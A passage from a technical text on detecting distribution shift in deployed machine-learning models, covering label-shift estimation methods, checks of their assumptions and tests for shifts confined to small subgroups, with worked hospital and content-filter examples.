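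Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, give a theoretical reason why models discard such information. Suppose every training image is a microscope slide of colon tissue. The fact that an image shows colon tissue then doesn't help to tell one tissue type from another. Their theorem describes training as a trade-off that minimizes

I(X; Z) − β · I(Z; Y)

where Z is the representation. The first term is the amount of information Z keeps about the input, and the second is the amount it provides about the label, weighted by β. Keeping information about the kind of image would increase the first term without improving the second. The best sufficient representation therefore contains none of it, provided that it is independent of the features that determine the class. Yang and colleagues call this loss domain feature collapse.

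Real training doesn't compress its inputs this completely, as they acknowledge, and their results suggest that much of the information survives. They adapted a network to colon slides and showed it eight other sets of images, including handwritten digits, house numbers and chest X-rays. They set each detector's threshold so that it correctly classified 95% of one group, either the slides or the other images, and measured its error rate on the remaining group. A detector based on confidence had an average error rate of 53%. The paper's abstract gives 53% as the figure for handwritten digits, but the detailed results give 38% for those. A detector based on distances between the same network's features had an error rate of 12.5%, which would be impossible if the features contained no information about the kind of image. Most of the failure in this experiment came from relying on confidence.

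### Raw inputs, independent encoders and combined detectors

Testing the raw inputs as well would have caught the sarcasm tags. But tests on raw images lose power when there are many pixels, and they also detect changes that are irrelevant to the task.

A detector can also use features from an encoder, a network that turns inputs into features, that was not trained for the monitored model's task. Yang and colleagues used DINOv2, which was trained on a broad collection of photographs. Its features separated the colon slides from the foreign images almost perfectly, with an average error rate of 0.0%. But for colon tissue types left out of the monitored network's training, the error rate was 67%, compared with 40% for a similar detector that used the monitored network's own features.

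Yang and colleagues therefore combine the two. DINOv2 first rejects images that are too far from the training images, and a second detector then checks the rest using the monitored network's features. The error rate fell to 0.2% on foreign images but stayed at 41.5% on unfamiliar tissue. The first step depends on clean training data, because its threshold is set to accept 99% of the training images. In a collection of rock photographs, a few odd pictures, such as one of a marble countertop, loosened the threshold so much that the error rate on foreign images was still 52.5%. Accepting 98% instead reduced it to 27.9%.

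An independent encoder also maps many inputs to the same features, so it helps only where its blind spots differ from the monitored model's. Changing the monitored model can reduce its accuracy. Li and colleagues examined training a model to be uncertain about a set of unusual images, which often helps it recognize new classes. In their experiment, this training also lowered the model's accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images, which it should have classified correctly.

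For whole batches, Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt ran the tests on class scores and on raw features together, with a Bonferroni correction for the pair. The table shows the share detected with 1,000 inputs for some of their simulated shifts.

| Simulated shift | Class scores | Raw features | Classifier telling new from old | Class scores and raw features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the largest class removed | 23% | 11% | 0% | 34% |
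| Slight noise in some columns | 74% | 96% | 100% | 99% |
| Small changes that flip the model's prediction | 72% | 77% | 70% | 98% |
| Rows far from the average made rarer | 4% | 20% | 10% | 34% |
| Only rows resembling the smallest class kept | 44% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The class scores were better at detecting a change in class frequencies, and the raw features were better at detecting most other changes. The combination did at least about as well as either in every row. Part of its lead may come from its alarm threshold, which Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt tuned to each dataset, while the single detectors appear to have used the standard 5% level. For class scores in two-class problems, for example, tuning raised the level of each test from the corrected 2.5% to 8.9% on average without exceeding the intended false-alarm rate.

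They also added the model's predictions to the features of the classifier that tells new inputs from old. The model computes its predictions from the same inputs, so in principle they add no information, but they could make a difference easier to find. With them, the classifier still detected only 1% of the shifts that removed part of the largest class.

In the review example, the shop can combine two detectors without raising the alarm threshold of four tags. Each test may have a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, and the four-tag alarm already stays below that. The shop would then learn that the tags have become more common while the model's outputs have not changed. A harmless change, such as more reviews written on phones, could also cause this pattern. The source labels can help distinguish a harmful change from a harmless one, because the model was already wrong about every tagged review in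 the source data.

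## Estimating a change in class frequencies without labels

When a detector shows that a hospital's patients have changed, the hospital may also want to know how many of them are now ill. The obvious method is to count the model's positive predictions. González and colleagues call this "classify and count" and point out that it inherits the model's bias. If false positives outnumber false negatives, for example, it overestimates how common the positive class is. Under label shift, an operator can correct this bias without new labels.

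### From predicted frequencies to true ones

Suppose a model flags X-rays that seem to show pneumonia, and 10% of patients in the source data are ill. The model flags 90% of the ill patients (its sensitivity) and 10% of the healthy ones (its false-positive rate). It therefore flags 0.1 · 90% + 0.9 · 10% = 18% of all patients, nearly twice the share who are ill. In deployment it flags 34% of patients.

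If this is label shift, the X-rays of ill patients look the same as before, and so do those of healthy patients. The model hasn't changed either, so it still flags 90% of the ill and 10% of the healthy. Writing π for the new share of ill patients,

34% = π · 90% + (1 − π) · 10%

π = (34% − 10%) / (90% − 10%) = 30%

*Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift* (Vaz, Izbicki and Stern, 2018) calls this the adjusted count and traces it to a 1966 paper by Gart and Buck, who worked on screening tests in epidemiology. Lipton and colleagues derived a version for any number of classes and named it black box shift estimation. Let ŷ be the predicted class, p a probability in the source data and q a probability in deployment.

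1. The prediction depends on the true class only through the input. If P(X|Y) is fixed, the model's error pattern within each class is fixed too, so q(ŷ|y) = p(ŷ|y).
2. Adding up over the true classes gives q(ŷ) = Σ_y p(ŷ|y) · q(y).
3. With the class weight w(y) = q(y)/p(y), this becomes q(ŷ) = Σ_y p(ŷ, y) · w(y).
4. There is one such equation for each predicted class, and one unknown weight for each true class. In matrix form, q_ŷ = C · w, so w = C⁻¹ · q_ŷ.

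C is the confusion matrix, which contains the share of source inputs for every combination of predicted and true class. Here it is

| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9% | 9% |
| Not flagged | 1% | 81% |

The two equations are 0.09 · w(ill) + 0.09 · w(healthy) = 0.34 and 0.01 · w(ill) + 0.81 · w(healthy) = 0.66. Their solution is w(ill) = 3 and w(healthy) ≈ 0.78, so illness is three times as common as before. The hospital can also use the weights to correct individual predictions. Half of the flagged patients in the source data were ill, but now 79% are (27 of every 34).

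The same calculation applies to the model that Lipton and colleagues imagine, which flagged 0.1% of patients in August and 5% in January. If it detects 70% of pneumonia cases and 0.1% of patients were ill in August, its false-positive rate must be 0.03%. The estimate for January is then 7.1%, which fits their suspicion that the true rate would be above 5%.

### Another explanation for the same predictions

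The model would also flag 34% of patients if only 10% were still ill but its false-positive rate had risen to 27.8%, perhaps because a new scanner leaves faint shadows:

0.1 · 90% + 0.9 · 27.8% = 34%

The model still classifies 90% of patients correctly in the outbreak, but only 74% with the new scanner, where only 26% of flagged patients are ill. An operator who sees only the predictions cannot tell the two cases apart, because the model flags 34% of patients in both. Even if the operator knows that sensitivity is still 90%, a flagged share of 34% is compatible with any illness rate from 0% to 37.8%, depending on the false-positive rate.

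### What the three assumptions exclude

Lipton and colleagues make three assumptions. The first is label shift, which excludes the new scanner and any disease variant that looks different on an X-ray. This assumption can also fail when an unrecorded variable affects both the input and the label. For example, older patients get pneumonia more often and may have different-looking lungs, so a change in patients' ages could change P(X|Y).

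The second assumption is that the source data contain every class that occurs in deployment. Suppose a new lung disease affects 10% of patients, and the model flags half of them. Nothing has changed among the other 90%, so 9% of all patients have pneumonia. The model now flags 21.2% of patients, and the formula gives a pneumonia rate of 14%, because it can only represent the new patients as a mixture of pneumonia patients and healthy ones.

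The third assumption is that the confusion matrix is invertible. With two classes, this means only that the model flags ill and healthy patients at different rates. A model that is wrong 90% of the time would work as well as one that is right 90% of the time, but a model that flags everyone would not work. The operator can check this before deployment using source labels.

It often fails when a class is so rare that the model never predicts it. In that case, Lipton and colleagues suggest using the model's scores instead of its predicted classes, or merging some classes and giving up on their separate frequencies. But no model can help if the inputs of one class are distributed exactly like a mixture of the others. For example, if bronchitis patients' X-rays looked exactly like an even mixture of pneumonia patients' and healthy patients' X-rays, then 20 more bronchitis patients would look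 like 10 more pneumonia patients and 10 more healthy ones. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) rules this out by requiring the input distributions of the classes to be linearly independent.

### How far off the estimate can be

Lipton and colleagues also bound the error. With n labeled source inputs, m deployment inputs, k classes and a constant c, the estimated weights ŵ satisfy, with high probability,

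‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (c / σ²) · (‖w‖² · log n / n + k · log m / m)

Here σ is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix. When the model barely distinguishes the classes, the matrix is nearly singular and σ is close to zero, so the error grows. The error also grows when the true weights are large, that is, when some class has become much more common.

A weak model makes the estimate imprecise because the two-class formula divides by the difference between the sensitivity and the false-positive rate, which is 80 percentage points here. With 1,000 deployment inputs, chance variation in the flagged share gives the 30% estimate a 95% margin of error of about 3.7 points. If the model flagged 55% of the ill and 45% of the healthy, the difference would be 10 points and the margin of error about 31 points.

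Large weights matter because the operator also has to estimate the model's error rates. Only 100 of the 1,000 labeled source patients are ill, so the sensitivity is not known exactly. At a new illness rate of 30%, errors in these rates add about 2.8 points of uncertainty, however many X-rays arrive in deployment. At 90%, where the weight for illness is 9, they add 6.6 points. With 500 ill and 500 healthy source patients, they would add only 3.0 points at that same 90% rate. Lipton and colleagues advise collecting equal numbers from each class where possible. Vaz and colleagues prove that no estimator can avoid this limit in general, because the smaller of the two samples, labeled source or unlabeled deployment, determines how fast the error can shrink.

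The bound is of little practical use for this hospital. It requires n > 80 · log(n) / σ², or about 120,000 labeled source inputs, but the estimate is already useful with 1,000.

The formula can give an impossible estimate. If the model flags 8% of patients, for example, the estimated illness rate is −2.5%. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero before using them. A negative estimate from a small window may be due to chance. But under label shift the flagged share should not fall below the false-positive rate of 10%, so 8% in a window of 100,000 patients would mean the label-shift assumption had failed.

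### Pulling uncertain estimates towards no shift

Inverting an estimated matrix can produce a badly wrong estimate. Suppose the weak model, which flags 55% of the ill and 45% of the healthy, flags 48% of deployment patients. The true illness rate is then 30%. But if the hospital measures a sensitivity of 47% on its 100 ill source patients, which is quite possible, the formula gives an illness rate of (48% − 45%) / (47% − 45%) = 150%.

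Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, therefore estimate the departure from no shift, θ = w − 1, and penalize large values. They choose the θ that minimizes

‖C · θ − b‖ + Δ · ‖θ‖

where b is the difference between the new and old frequencies of the predicted classes, and Δ reflects the uncertainty in the confusion matrix. They then use the weights 1 + λθ, with λ between 0 and 1. With very few deployment inputs they set λ to 0, which leaves the model uncorrected. Their error bound no longer requires a minimum sample size, and in their experiments with large shifts and many deployment inputs, the error in the weights was about a tenth of that of earlier methods.

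This caution makes sense for correcting a model, since a bad correction can do more harm than none. It is a drawback for monitoring, because with little data the method estimates little or no shift even if the class frequencies have changed a great deal.

### Expectation-maximization

An older method uses the model's scores instead of its predicted classes. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published it in 2002, and Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, revived it for neural networks. It looks for the class frequencies under which the deployment inputs are most probable, by expectation-maximization (EM):

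1. Start with the class frequencies of the source data.
2. For each deployment input, multiply the model's probability for each class by the ratio of that class's estimated new frequency to its old one. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
3. Average these probabilities over all deployment inputs. The averages are the new estimate of the class frequencies.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

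Suppose the pneumonia model gives every flagged patient a 50% probability of illness and every other patient 1.2%, which are the true rates in the source data. With 34% of patients flagged, the first average is 0.34 · 50% + 0.66 · 1.2% = 17.8%. Illness now seems 1.78 times as common, so step 2 raises the probability for a flagged patient to 66%. The next three averages are 24.0%, 27.4% and 28.9%, and they approach the 30% found by inverting the matrix. Alexandari and colleagues prove that the likelihood is concave, so the procedure cannot get stuck at a worse solution.

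If the change were a covariate shift, a flagged patient would be as likely to be ill as before, and the first average, 17.8%, would be the correct illness rate. The later steps give a different estimate only because the method assumes label shift.

EM needs calibrated scores, meaning that 70% of the source patients with a score of 70%, for example, should be ill. Neural networks are often overconfident. If the model gave flagged patients 90% and everyone else 0%, EM would estimate an illness rate of 17% even if nothing had changed and the true rate was still 10%.

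Alexandari and colleagues therefore first use held-out source data to adjust the scores. A popular method, temperature scaling, divides all the network's raw scores by a single number, but they found that it left systematic errors in the class frequencies. A version that also applies a correction for each class worked better. EM with this version outperformed both black box shift estimation and the regularized variant on handwritten digits, small photographs and images of diabetic eye disease.

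They also take the old class frequencies from the model's average scores instead of the source labels. This prevents a false report of shift when nothing has changed, but it doesn't replace calibration. With the overconfident scores above and 34% of patients flagged, EM would then estimate that illness had doubled, when it had tripled.

### Why the scores help

*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) explains why calibrated EM does better than black box shift estimation. Both methods reduce each input to a simpler summary, then look for the class weights that best reproduce the distribution of those summaries in deployment. EM keeps the classifier's scores, while black box shift estimation keeps only the predicted class and therefore counts a patient with a score of 55% as much as one with 99%.

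To test this explanation, they ran EM with only the information in the confusion matrix, as in the example with two scores, and it did about as well as black box shift estimation. With the full calibrated scores, EM's mean squared error was 2 to 10 times lower than that of the other methods, depending on the size of the shift. The advantage therefore comes from the finer scores, not from maximizing the likelihood.

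Garg and colleagues also split the error of EM into a part that shrinks as more deployment inputs arrive and a part due to imperfect calibration, which more deployment inputs cannot remove. A finer calibration keeps more information but needs more source labels to avoid overfitting. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) reports a method that consistently beats calibrated EM on MNIST and CIFAR-10, though the method also assumes label shift.

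### When the classes themselves change

Lipton and colleagues recommend their method as one of the first things to try even when label shift doesn't hold. Experiments by González and colleagues are a reason for more caution. They simulated several kinds of shift in two-class problems and found that many methods that work well under label shift did not work well under other kinds, and that no method worked well under all of them.

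Lang and Liu (2025), in *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift*, relax the assumption. They point out that since COVID-19, patients with a known disease may show different symptoms than before. They therefore allow P(X|Y) to change, but only by the same factor h(x) in every class:

q(x|y) = h(x) · p(x|y)

Under this assumption, an input that becomes twice as common among ill patients must also become twice as common among healthy ones. Lang and Liu prove that the new class frequencies can still be identified if no source class has disappeared and the classes' input distributions are linearly independent.

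For example, suppose X-rays show clear signs of pneumonia, doubtful signs or none. In the source data, the shares are 60%, 30% and 10% among ill patients and 10%, 30% and 60% among healthy ones. Later, the share of doubtful signs doubles to 60% in both groups, and the other shares shrink by three sevenths. If 30% of patients are now ill, a model that flags only clear signs will flag 14.3% of patients. Black box shift estimation then gives an illness rate of (14.3% − 10%) / (60% − 10%) = 8.6%. EM still gives 30% if it uses the correct source probability of illness for each of the three X-ray results.

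But the relaxed assumption also rules out the new scanner, which changed the X-rays of only the healthy patients. It is another assumption about the unseen labels, and nobody can confirm it from the inputs alone.

*RLSbench* (2023) tests popular methods for adapting a model to unlabeled deployment data when class frequencies change and P(X|Y) also changes somewhat. The methods often helped when class frequencies stayed the same, but they made models less accurate than the original when the frequencies changed severely. Rebalancing the data and reweighting the final classifier by estimated class frequencies significantly improved the results, so even a rough estimate can be useful.

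### Frequencies that keep changing

So far, we have assumed that the class frequencies change once and then stay fixed. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) notes that most earlier methods assume this too, and also that the operator can collect enough deployment inputs before making an estimate. The first assumption can fail in an epidemic, when the illness rate may rise every day.

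Lipton and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off between noise and delay. Suppose 100 patients arrive each day and the illness rate, now around 12%, rises by one percentage point a day. An estimate from today's patients has a standard error of about 5 points. Using the last seven days reduces the standard error to about 2 points, but the estimate is then 3 points too low on average because the rate was lower earlier in the week.

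*Online Label Shift* (Baby, Garg and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a regression problem. With the pneumonia model, each flagged patient gives a crude estimate of the illness rate, (1 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 112.5%, and each unflagged patient gives (0 − 0.1) / 0.8 = −12.5%. Neither value is a possible rate, but under label shift the estimates are correct on average. An online regression method smooths them into a curve. The method guarantees errors close to the smallest possible, even if the user doesn't know how fast the frequencies change. In the paper's experiments, the corrections often improved accuracy by 1 to 3%. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) instead updates EM as inputs arrive and combines it with prior beliefs about the class frequencies.

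Because these methods assume a fixed P(X|Y) throughout, a scanner that slowly deteriorates would look to them like a slowly growing epidemic.

### Checking the label-shift assumption

Label shift does have a consequence that an operator can test. If only the class frequencies have changed, deployment inputs are a new mixture of the same classes, and the operator can recreate that mixture from the source data. Lipton and colleagues suggest the following check:

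1. Estimate the class weights.
2. Give each source input the weight of its class. In the pneumonia example, each ill patient counts as 3 patients and each healthy one as 0.78.
3. Compare the weighted source inputs with the deployment inputs by a kernel two-sample test, allowing for the error in the estimated weights.

The comparison must use more than the predicted classes, because black box shift estimation sets the weights to make the predicted frequencies match. Unless it had to remove a negative weight, they will match whether or not the assumption is true.

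Suppose the hospital also records fever, which 60% of ill and 10% of healthy source patients have. If 30% of patients are now ill, 0.3 · 60% + 0.7 · 10% = 25% should have a fever. If a new scanner caused the extra flags and only 10% are ill, 15% should have a fever. With 1,000 patients, the check would easily detect this difference and reject label shift.

The estimate can still be useful when a test rejects label shift, because a large enough sample will reveal even tiny departures from it. Some departures are also harmless. Vaz and colleagues show that the adjusted count requires only that the distribution of the model's outputs within each class stay the same. Adding a border to every X-ray would cause a test on the images to reject label shift, but the estimate would still be correct if the model ignored the border.

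Passing the check doesn't prove label shift, however much data the hospital has. It shows only that the inputs look like some mixture of the source classes. Suppose each combination of flag and fever becomes as common as in an outbreak, but only because doctors have begun to refer patients with more severe symptoms. A patient with a given combination is as likely to be ill as before, so this is covariate shift. The check still passes because the inputs are the same as in an outbreak, but if flags and fevers are independent within each group, about 21% of patients are ill instead of the 30% in an outbreak. In their work on estimating accuracy, Garg and colleagues demonstrated the same ambiguity with a mixture of two bell curves.

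Pure concept drift, such as the ban on posts about the weight-loss drug, passes this check most easily, because the estimated weights are all 1 and the source inputs match the new ones without reweighting.

A few labels can help distinguish between explanations that fit the unlabeled inputs equally well. Among 20 randomly chosen flagged patients, doctors should find about 16 with pneumonia if there is an outbreak, 5 if the scanner is at fault, and 10 if the change is a covariate shift in which half of all flagged patients are ill. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) provides a formal test for labels that arrive one at a time. The user proposes a correction in advance, for example from knowledge of the outbreak, and the test checks whether the labels are consistent with it. The test doesn't estimate the size of the shift, and the paper still recommends methods such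 as black box shift estimation for that.

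## Shifts confined to small groups of inputs

A monitor usually tests all inputs together, so it can easily miss a shift that affects only a few of them. Suppose one group of users writes 1% of the posts that a content filter checks. They start using new slang, and the filter's error rate on their posts rises from 5% to 50%. If the rate stays at 5% for everyone else, the overall error rate rises only from 5% to 5.45%. *TRIAGE*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, warns that stable overall figures can hide drift within vulnerable populations.

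Overall accuracy also changes when groups grow or shrink. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) shows that the effect depends on how much the groups' shares change, how far their error rates differ, and whether the groups that grow have high or low error rates. Rare groups can have high error rates because a model trained to minimize its average error may rely on a pattern that holds only in the majority group.

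### How a large window dilutes a small group

Let P be the distribution of inputs in the source data. In deployment, a fraction e of inputs comes from a new distribution N, and the rest still comes from P. The monitor then receives inputs from the mixture

Q(x) = (1 − e) · P(x) + e · N(x)

Subtracting P(x) from both sides gives

Q(x) − P(x) = e · (N(x) − P(x))

The mixture Q differs from the source distribution P by only e times as much as the new inputs do. The total variation distance (TV) between P and Q is therefore at most e, and so is the largest gap between their cumulative distributions, which a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is designed to detect. The best classifier for distinguishing inputs from P and Q is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, which is at most 50% + e/2, or 50.5% for a group of 1%. If the new inputs replace the same group's old ones, as in the slang example, the factor is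 still e.

Chance differences between two samples of n inputs shrink only in proportion to 1/√n, so detecting a gap a tenth as large takes 100 times as many inputs. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level raises an alarm if the gap exceeds about 1.36 · √(2/n). Setting this equal to e gives

n ≈ 3.7 / e²

In the best case, the test needs about 370 inputs per sample to detect a shift confined to 10% of inputs about half the time, and about 37,000 per sample if the shift is confined to 1%. To detect the 1% shift equally often, the best possible classifier needs about 27,000 test inputs, plus those used to train it.

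Simulations by Rabanser and colleagues show the same tendency. Using 10,000 images, tests on class scores detected 66% of shifts when a tenth of the images were altered and 86% when all were.

### Where the group lies

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap reaches its maximum, e, only if all the group's inputs lie beyond all the old ones. Detecting the shift then doesn't require 37,000 inputs, because a single input in a previously empty region reveals the change. The chance that n inputs include at least one member of the group is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. This chance reaches 95% with about 300 inputs if the group makes up 1% of inputs, and with 29 if it makes up 10%.

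Between these extremes, the number of inputs needed depends on how common the group was before the shift. The table shows roughly how many inputs a test of one group's share needs to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of one percentage point. These numbers apply when the source dataset is very large and the operator knows which group to count.

| Share in source data | Share in deployment | Inputs needed |
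|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 19,600 |
| 10% | 11% | 7,200 |
| 1% | 2% | 980 |
| 0% | 1% | 160 |

The rise is the same in every row, but a share near 50% varies much more by chance than a share near zero. Power therefore depends on where the group lies as well as on its size.

If a detector raises an alarm at the first input in a region where the source data has none, it needs good evidence that the region is normally empty. Even if none of 10,000 source inputs fall in the region, its true share could be 0.03%. A window of 300 inputs would then include at least one from the region about 9% of the time without any shift.

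The detector must also be able to distinguish the new inputs from familiar ones. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) tested 40 methods for recognizing unfamiliar images, mostly on medical and industrial pictures containing artefacts. Their performance varied with the artefact's color, dropping more for methods that use a network's features than for those that use its confidence.

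### Familiar inputs in unfamiliar proportions

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection, which checks each input separately, might suit cases where only 10% of inputs have changed. This can work if the changed inputs are individually unusual, but not if a familiar group has merely become more common, because each of its members still resembles the source data.

Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the difference in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, using handwritten digits and ODIN, a detector based on a classifier's confidence. They set its threshold to accept 95% of source images. ODIN flagged 80% of new fives when the source data contained none. When the source data contained all ten digits and the new images were all fives, it flagged 4% of them, which is no more than the 5% of source images it flags anyway.

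Tests on whole batches can detect such changes. *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2023) used tissue images from five hospitals. A tumor detector trained on images from all five was right 92.6% of the time at one hospital and 75.9% at another. When the researchers took the new images from a single hospital, a classifier trained to tell new images from old ones detected the change very reliably. A kernel test with a learned kernel also did well once it had about 50 images. Tests on the tumor detector's class scores were less reliable, although such tests had done best in the comparison by Rabanser and colleagues.

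Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, studied 130,486 images of the retina. Their model grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. Its sensitivity to cases needing referral ranged from 50% to 79% across ethnic groups, though the lowest figure comes from a group with only 261 test images. They simulated shifts by taking all deployment images from one group. The table shows how well the classifier that tells new images from old detected these shifts, using 500 test images from each period.

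| New images only from | Share in source data | Training images per period | Shifts detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans too poor to interpret | 0% | 100 | 100% |
| White patients | 11% | 100 | 100% |
| Asian patients | 6% | 500 | 100% |
| Patients with other diseases | 10% | 500 | 100% |
| Scans of merely adequate quality | 40% | 500 | 100% |
| Latin American patients | 69% | 2,000 | nearly 100% |
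| Women | 60% | 30,000 | 79% |

Fifty test images were enough to detect the shift to uninterpretable scans. Shifts towards groups that were rarer in the source data were generally easier to detect, and Koch and colleagues suggest that such a shift resembles the arrival of a new kind of input. This agrees with the mixture calculation, in which a deployment sample of only Asian patients replaces 94% of the source distribution, while one of only Latin American patients replaces 31%. The shift to only women was the hardest to detect because women made up most of the source data and even human experts cannot tell a patient's sex from a retinal image.

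All these shifts are far larger than the change in the slang example. If the share of women rose from 60% to 61% instead of to 100%, every gap would be a fortieth as large. By the 1/e² rule, a test with the same classifier would need about 1,600 times as many test images, or 800,000 instead of 500.

In the 2023 study, Koch and colleagues also varied the strength of a shift. They report that the classifier detected it reliably even when they over-represented low-quality images by a factor of five, which they call "small". But these images already made up 40% of the source data, so this factor raises their share to about 77%. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the method can detect a change in a small group.

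How well a detector works can also depend on the model it monitors. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) adjust part of a model so that it contradicts its own predictions on a new batch while staying accurate on labeled source examples. They raise an alarm if this contradiction is easier to produce than it was with source batches. On tissue images from different hospitals, with a 5% false-alarm rate, the method detected 19% of shifted batches for the model TabPFN and 100% for the model TabICL. On photographs of birds against unusual backgrounds, it detected 46% for TabPFN and 99% for TabICL. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the part of TabPFN they adjust is too small to respond to subtle changes in groups.

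The AUROC rose from chance level to 100% as the share of birds on unusual backgrounds gradually increased. But each batch in the experiment contained 128 inputs, so a group making up 1% of inputs would be absent from 28% of batches.

### Testing known groups separately

If the platform records which group wrote each post, it can test that group's posts on their own. Suppose the slang changes some feature of the posts, such as their length, enough to produce a Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap of 0.5 within the group. Among all posts, the gap is only 0.005, and the test needs about 150,000 posts per sample for an even chance of an alarm. Within the group, it needs about 15 old posts and 15 new ones, and a window of 1,500 posts contains 15 from the group on average. Testing the group separately makes the required window proportional to 1/e instead of 1/e², where e is the group's share of all posts.

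The platform needs larger samples when it tests many groups. With 100 groups and a Bonferroni correction, each test needs about 33 posts per sample instead of 15, so the window grows to about 3,300 posts. That is still a large reduction in the number of posts needed. The number of possible groups is a bigger problem. Twenty yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a user is over 60 or writes on a phone, define more than a million combinations, most of which will never have enough members to test.

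The operator must also have recorded the right attributes. Koch and colleagues note in all three studies that the attributes defining important groups are often unmeasured or unidentified. Testing a group's inputs separately still can't reveal pure concept drift within it.

### Searching for unknown groups

An operator who knows which group to check needs only a few labels. If the filter's error rate on the group has risen from 5% to 50%, an alarm set to go off at three or more errors among ten labeled posts from the group would detect the change 95% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 1.2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the resulting drop in overall accuracy, the operator would need to label about 19,000 randomly chosen posts.

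When nobody knows which group to check, the operator has to check many, and often at least one will look bad by chance. Among 100 groups with ten labeled posts each and an error rate of 5%, at least one group will have three or more errors 69% of the time. To keep the overall false-alarm rate below 5%, the operator must flag a group only at five or more errors, which reduces the chance of detecting the affected group from 95% to 62%.

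*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) proposes a two-stage search that first tests whether any sufficiently large group has suffered an unacceptable loss of performance, and then tests which variables might explain the loss. According to the paper, no earlier method specifically targeted shifts that harm one group disproportionately. In the same year, Dolin and colleagues proposed a related test that compares the joint distribution of inputs and whether each prediction was correct before and after a change, and looks for the group in which this distribution changed most. The user sets a minimum group size in advance on clinical grounds. A high minimum leaves fewer groups to search, but a shift in a smaller group may go unnoticed.

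Both searches need labels to measure performance. A classifier trained to distinguish new inputs from old ones needs neither labels nor a list of groups, but it can barely do better than guessing when only 1% of inputs have changed.

### Tests designed for sparse mixtures

Statisticians have developed tests for samples in which only a few values have changed. Donoho and Jin proposed one called higher criticism in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, which appeared in 2004. Huang (2020), in *Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures in a Two-Sample Problem*, studied a version that compares m old values with n new ones. It calculates the following for every cut-off t and takes the largest result:

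HC(t) = √(mn / (m + n)) · (F_old(t) − F_new(t)) / √(H(t) · (1 − H(t)))

F_old and F_new are the same shares as in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, and H is the corresponding share in the pooled data. The added denominator is small where few values lie above the cut-off, so a gap there gets more weight than an equal gap in the middle of the distribution.

Suppose a measurement has 10,000 old values and 10,000 new ones. The old values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and so do 99% of the new ones. The other 100 new values are centered on 4. The largest expected Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap is 0.0095, about half of the 0.019 needed for an alarm. But about 98 new values exceed 3, compared with 14 old ones. At a cut-off of 3, higher criticism gives a value of about 8, far more than chance would produce.

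Huang proves that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test loses all its power in large samples if the group's share shrinks faster than 1/√n, however extreme the group's values are. For 10,000 inputs, 1/√n is 1%. Higher criticism can detect such sparse groups whenever any test can, in the limit of very large samples and for the family of bell-shaped distributions he considers. In a window of realistic size, it may need a larger shift than in that limit. For example, if 10 of 10,000 new values came from a group centered on 3, the number above 3 would rise from about 14 to 18 or 19, which could easily happen by chance.

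An even simpler test, the tail-run test, counts the new values that are larger than every old value. With samples of equal size and no shift, the count reaches five only about 3% of the time. In the example with 100 values centered on 4, it would typically be around 50. The test looks for inputs beyond the source data without requiring a region to be chosen in advance.

All of these tests still depend on where the group lies. If the 100 changed values were near 0, they would be hidden among thousands of ordinary ones, and higher criticism would have little advantage. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) derives a general detection limit from the likelihood ratio of the changed and unchanged distributions, evaluated at a suitable quantile of the unchanged one. The best test can also depend on the source distribution. *Detection of Sparse Mixtures* (Arias-Castro and Ying,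 2018) shows that higher criticism falls short of the limit when the source data follow a power law, in which extreme values are fairly common. A scan statistic, which looks for an interval containing too many values, reaches the limit in that case.

Most monitored inputs have many features, and *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) reports that it is unclear whether higher criticism can be adapted to give optimal tests for such inputs. An operator can still apply higher criticism by reducing each input to a single number, such as its distance from the source data, but the test can then detect a small group only if its members have unusual values of that number.

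### Waiting for more inputs

An operator can also collect inputs for longer before testing. A hospital with 500 patients a day needs 74 days to collect 37,000 inputs. If the model's error rate has risen from 5% to 50% for a group that makes up 1% of patients, the model will have made about 170 additional errors by then. Even with 37,000 inputs, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test has at best about an even chance of raising an alarm.

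A long window also dilutes a shift that has just begun. Halfway through the 74 days, the group's changed inputs make up only 0.5% of a 74-day window, so the gap is half as large. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends control charts, which plot a summary statistic over time and raise an alarm when it leaves its normal range. A well-designed chart keeps false alarms below a chosen rate while making the delay as short as possible, but it can't remove the delay if only five patients from the affected group arrive each day. Dolin and colleagues describe detecting gradual decline in particular patient groups from limited data as an open problem.

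## When a shift harms accuracy, and what a silent detector proves

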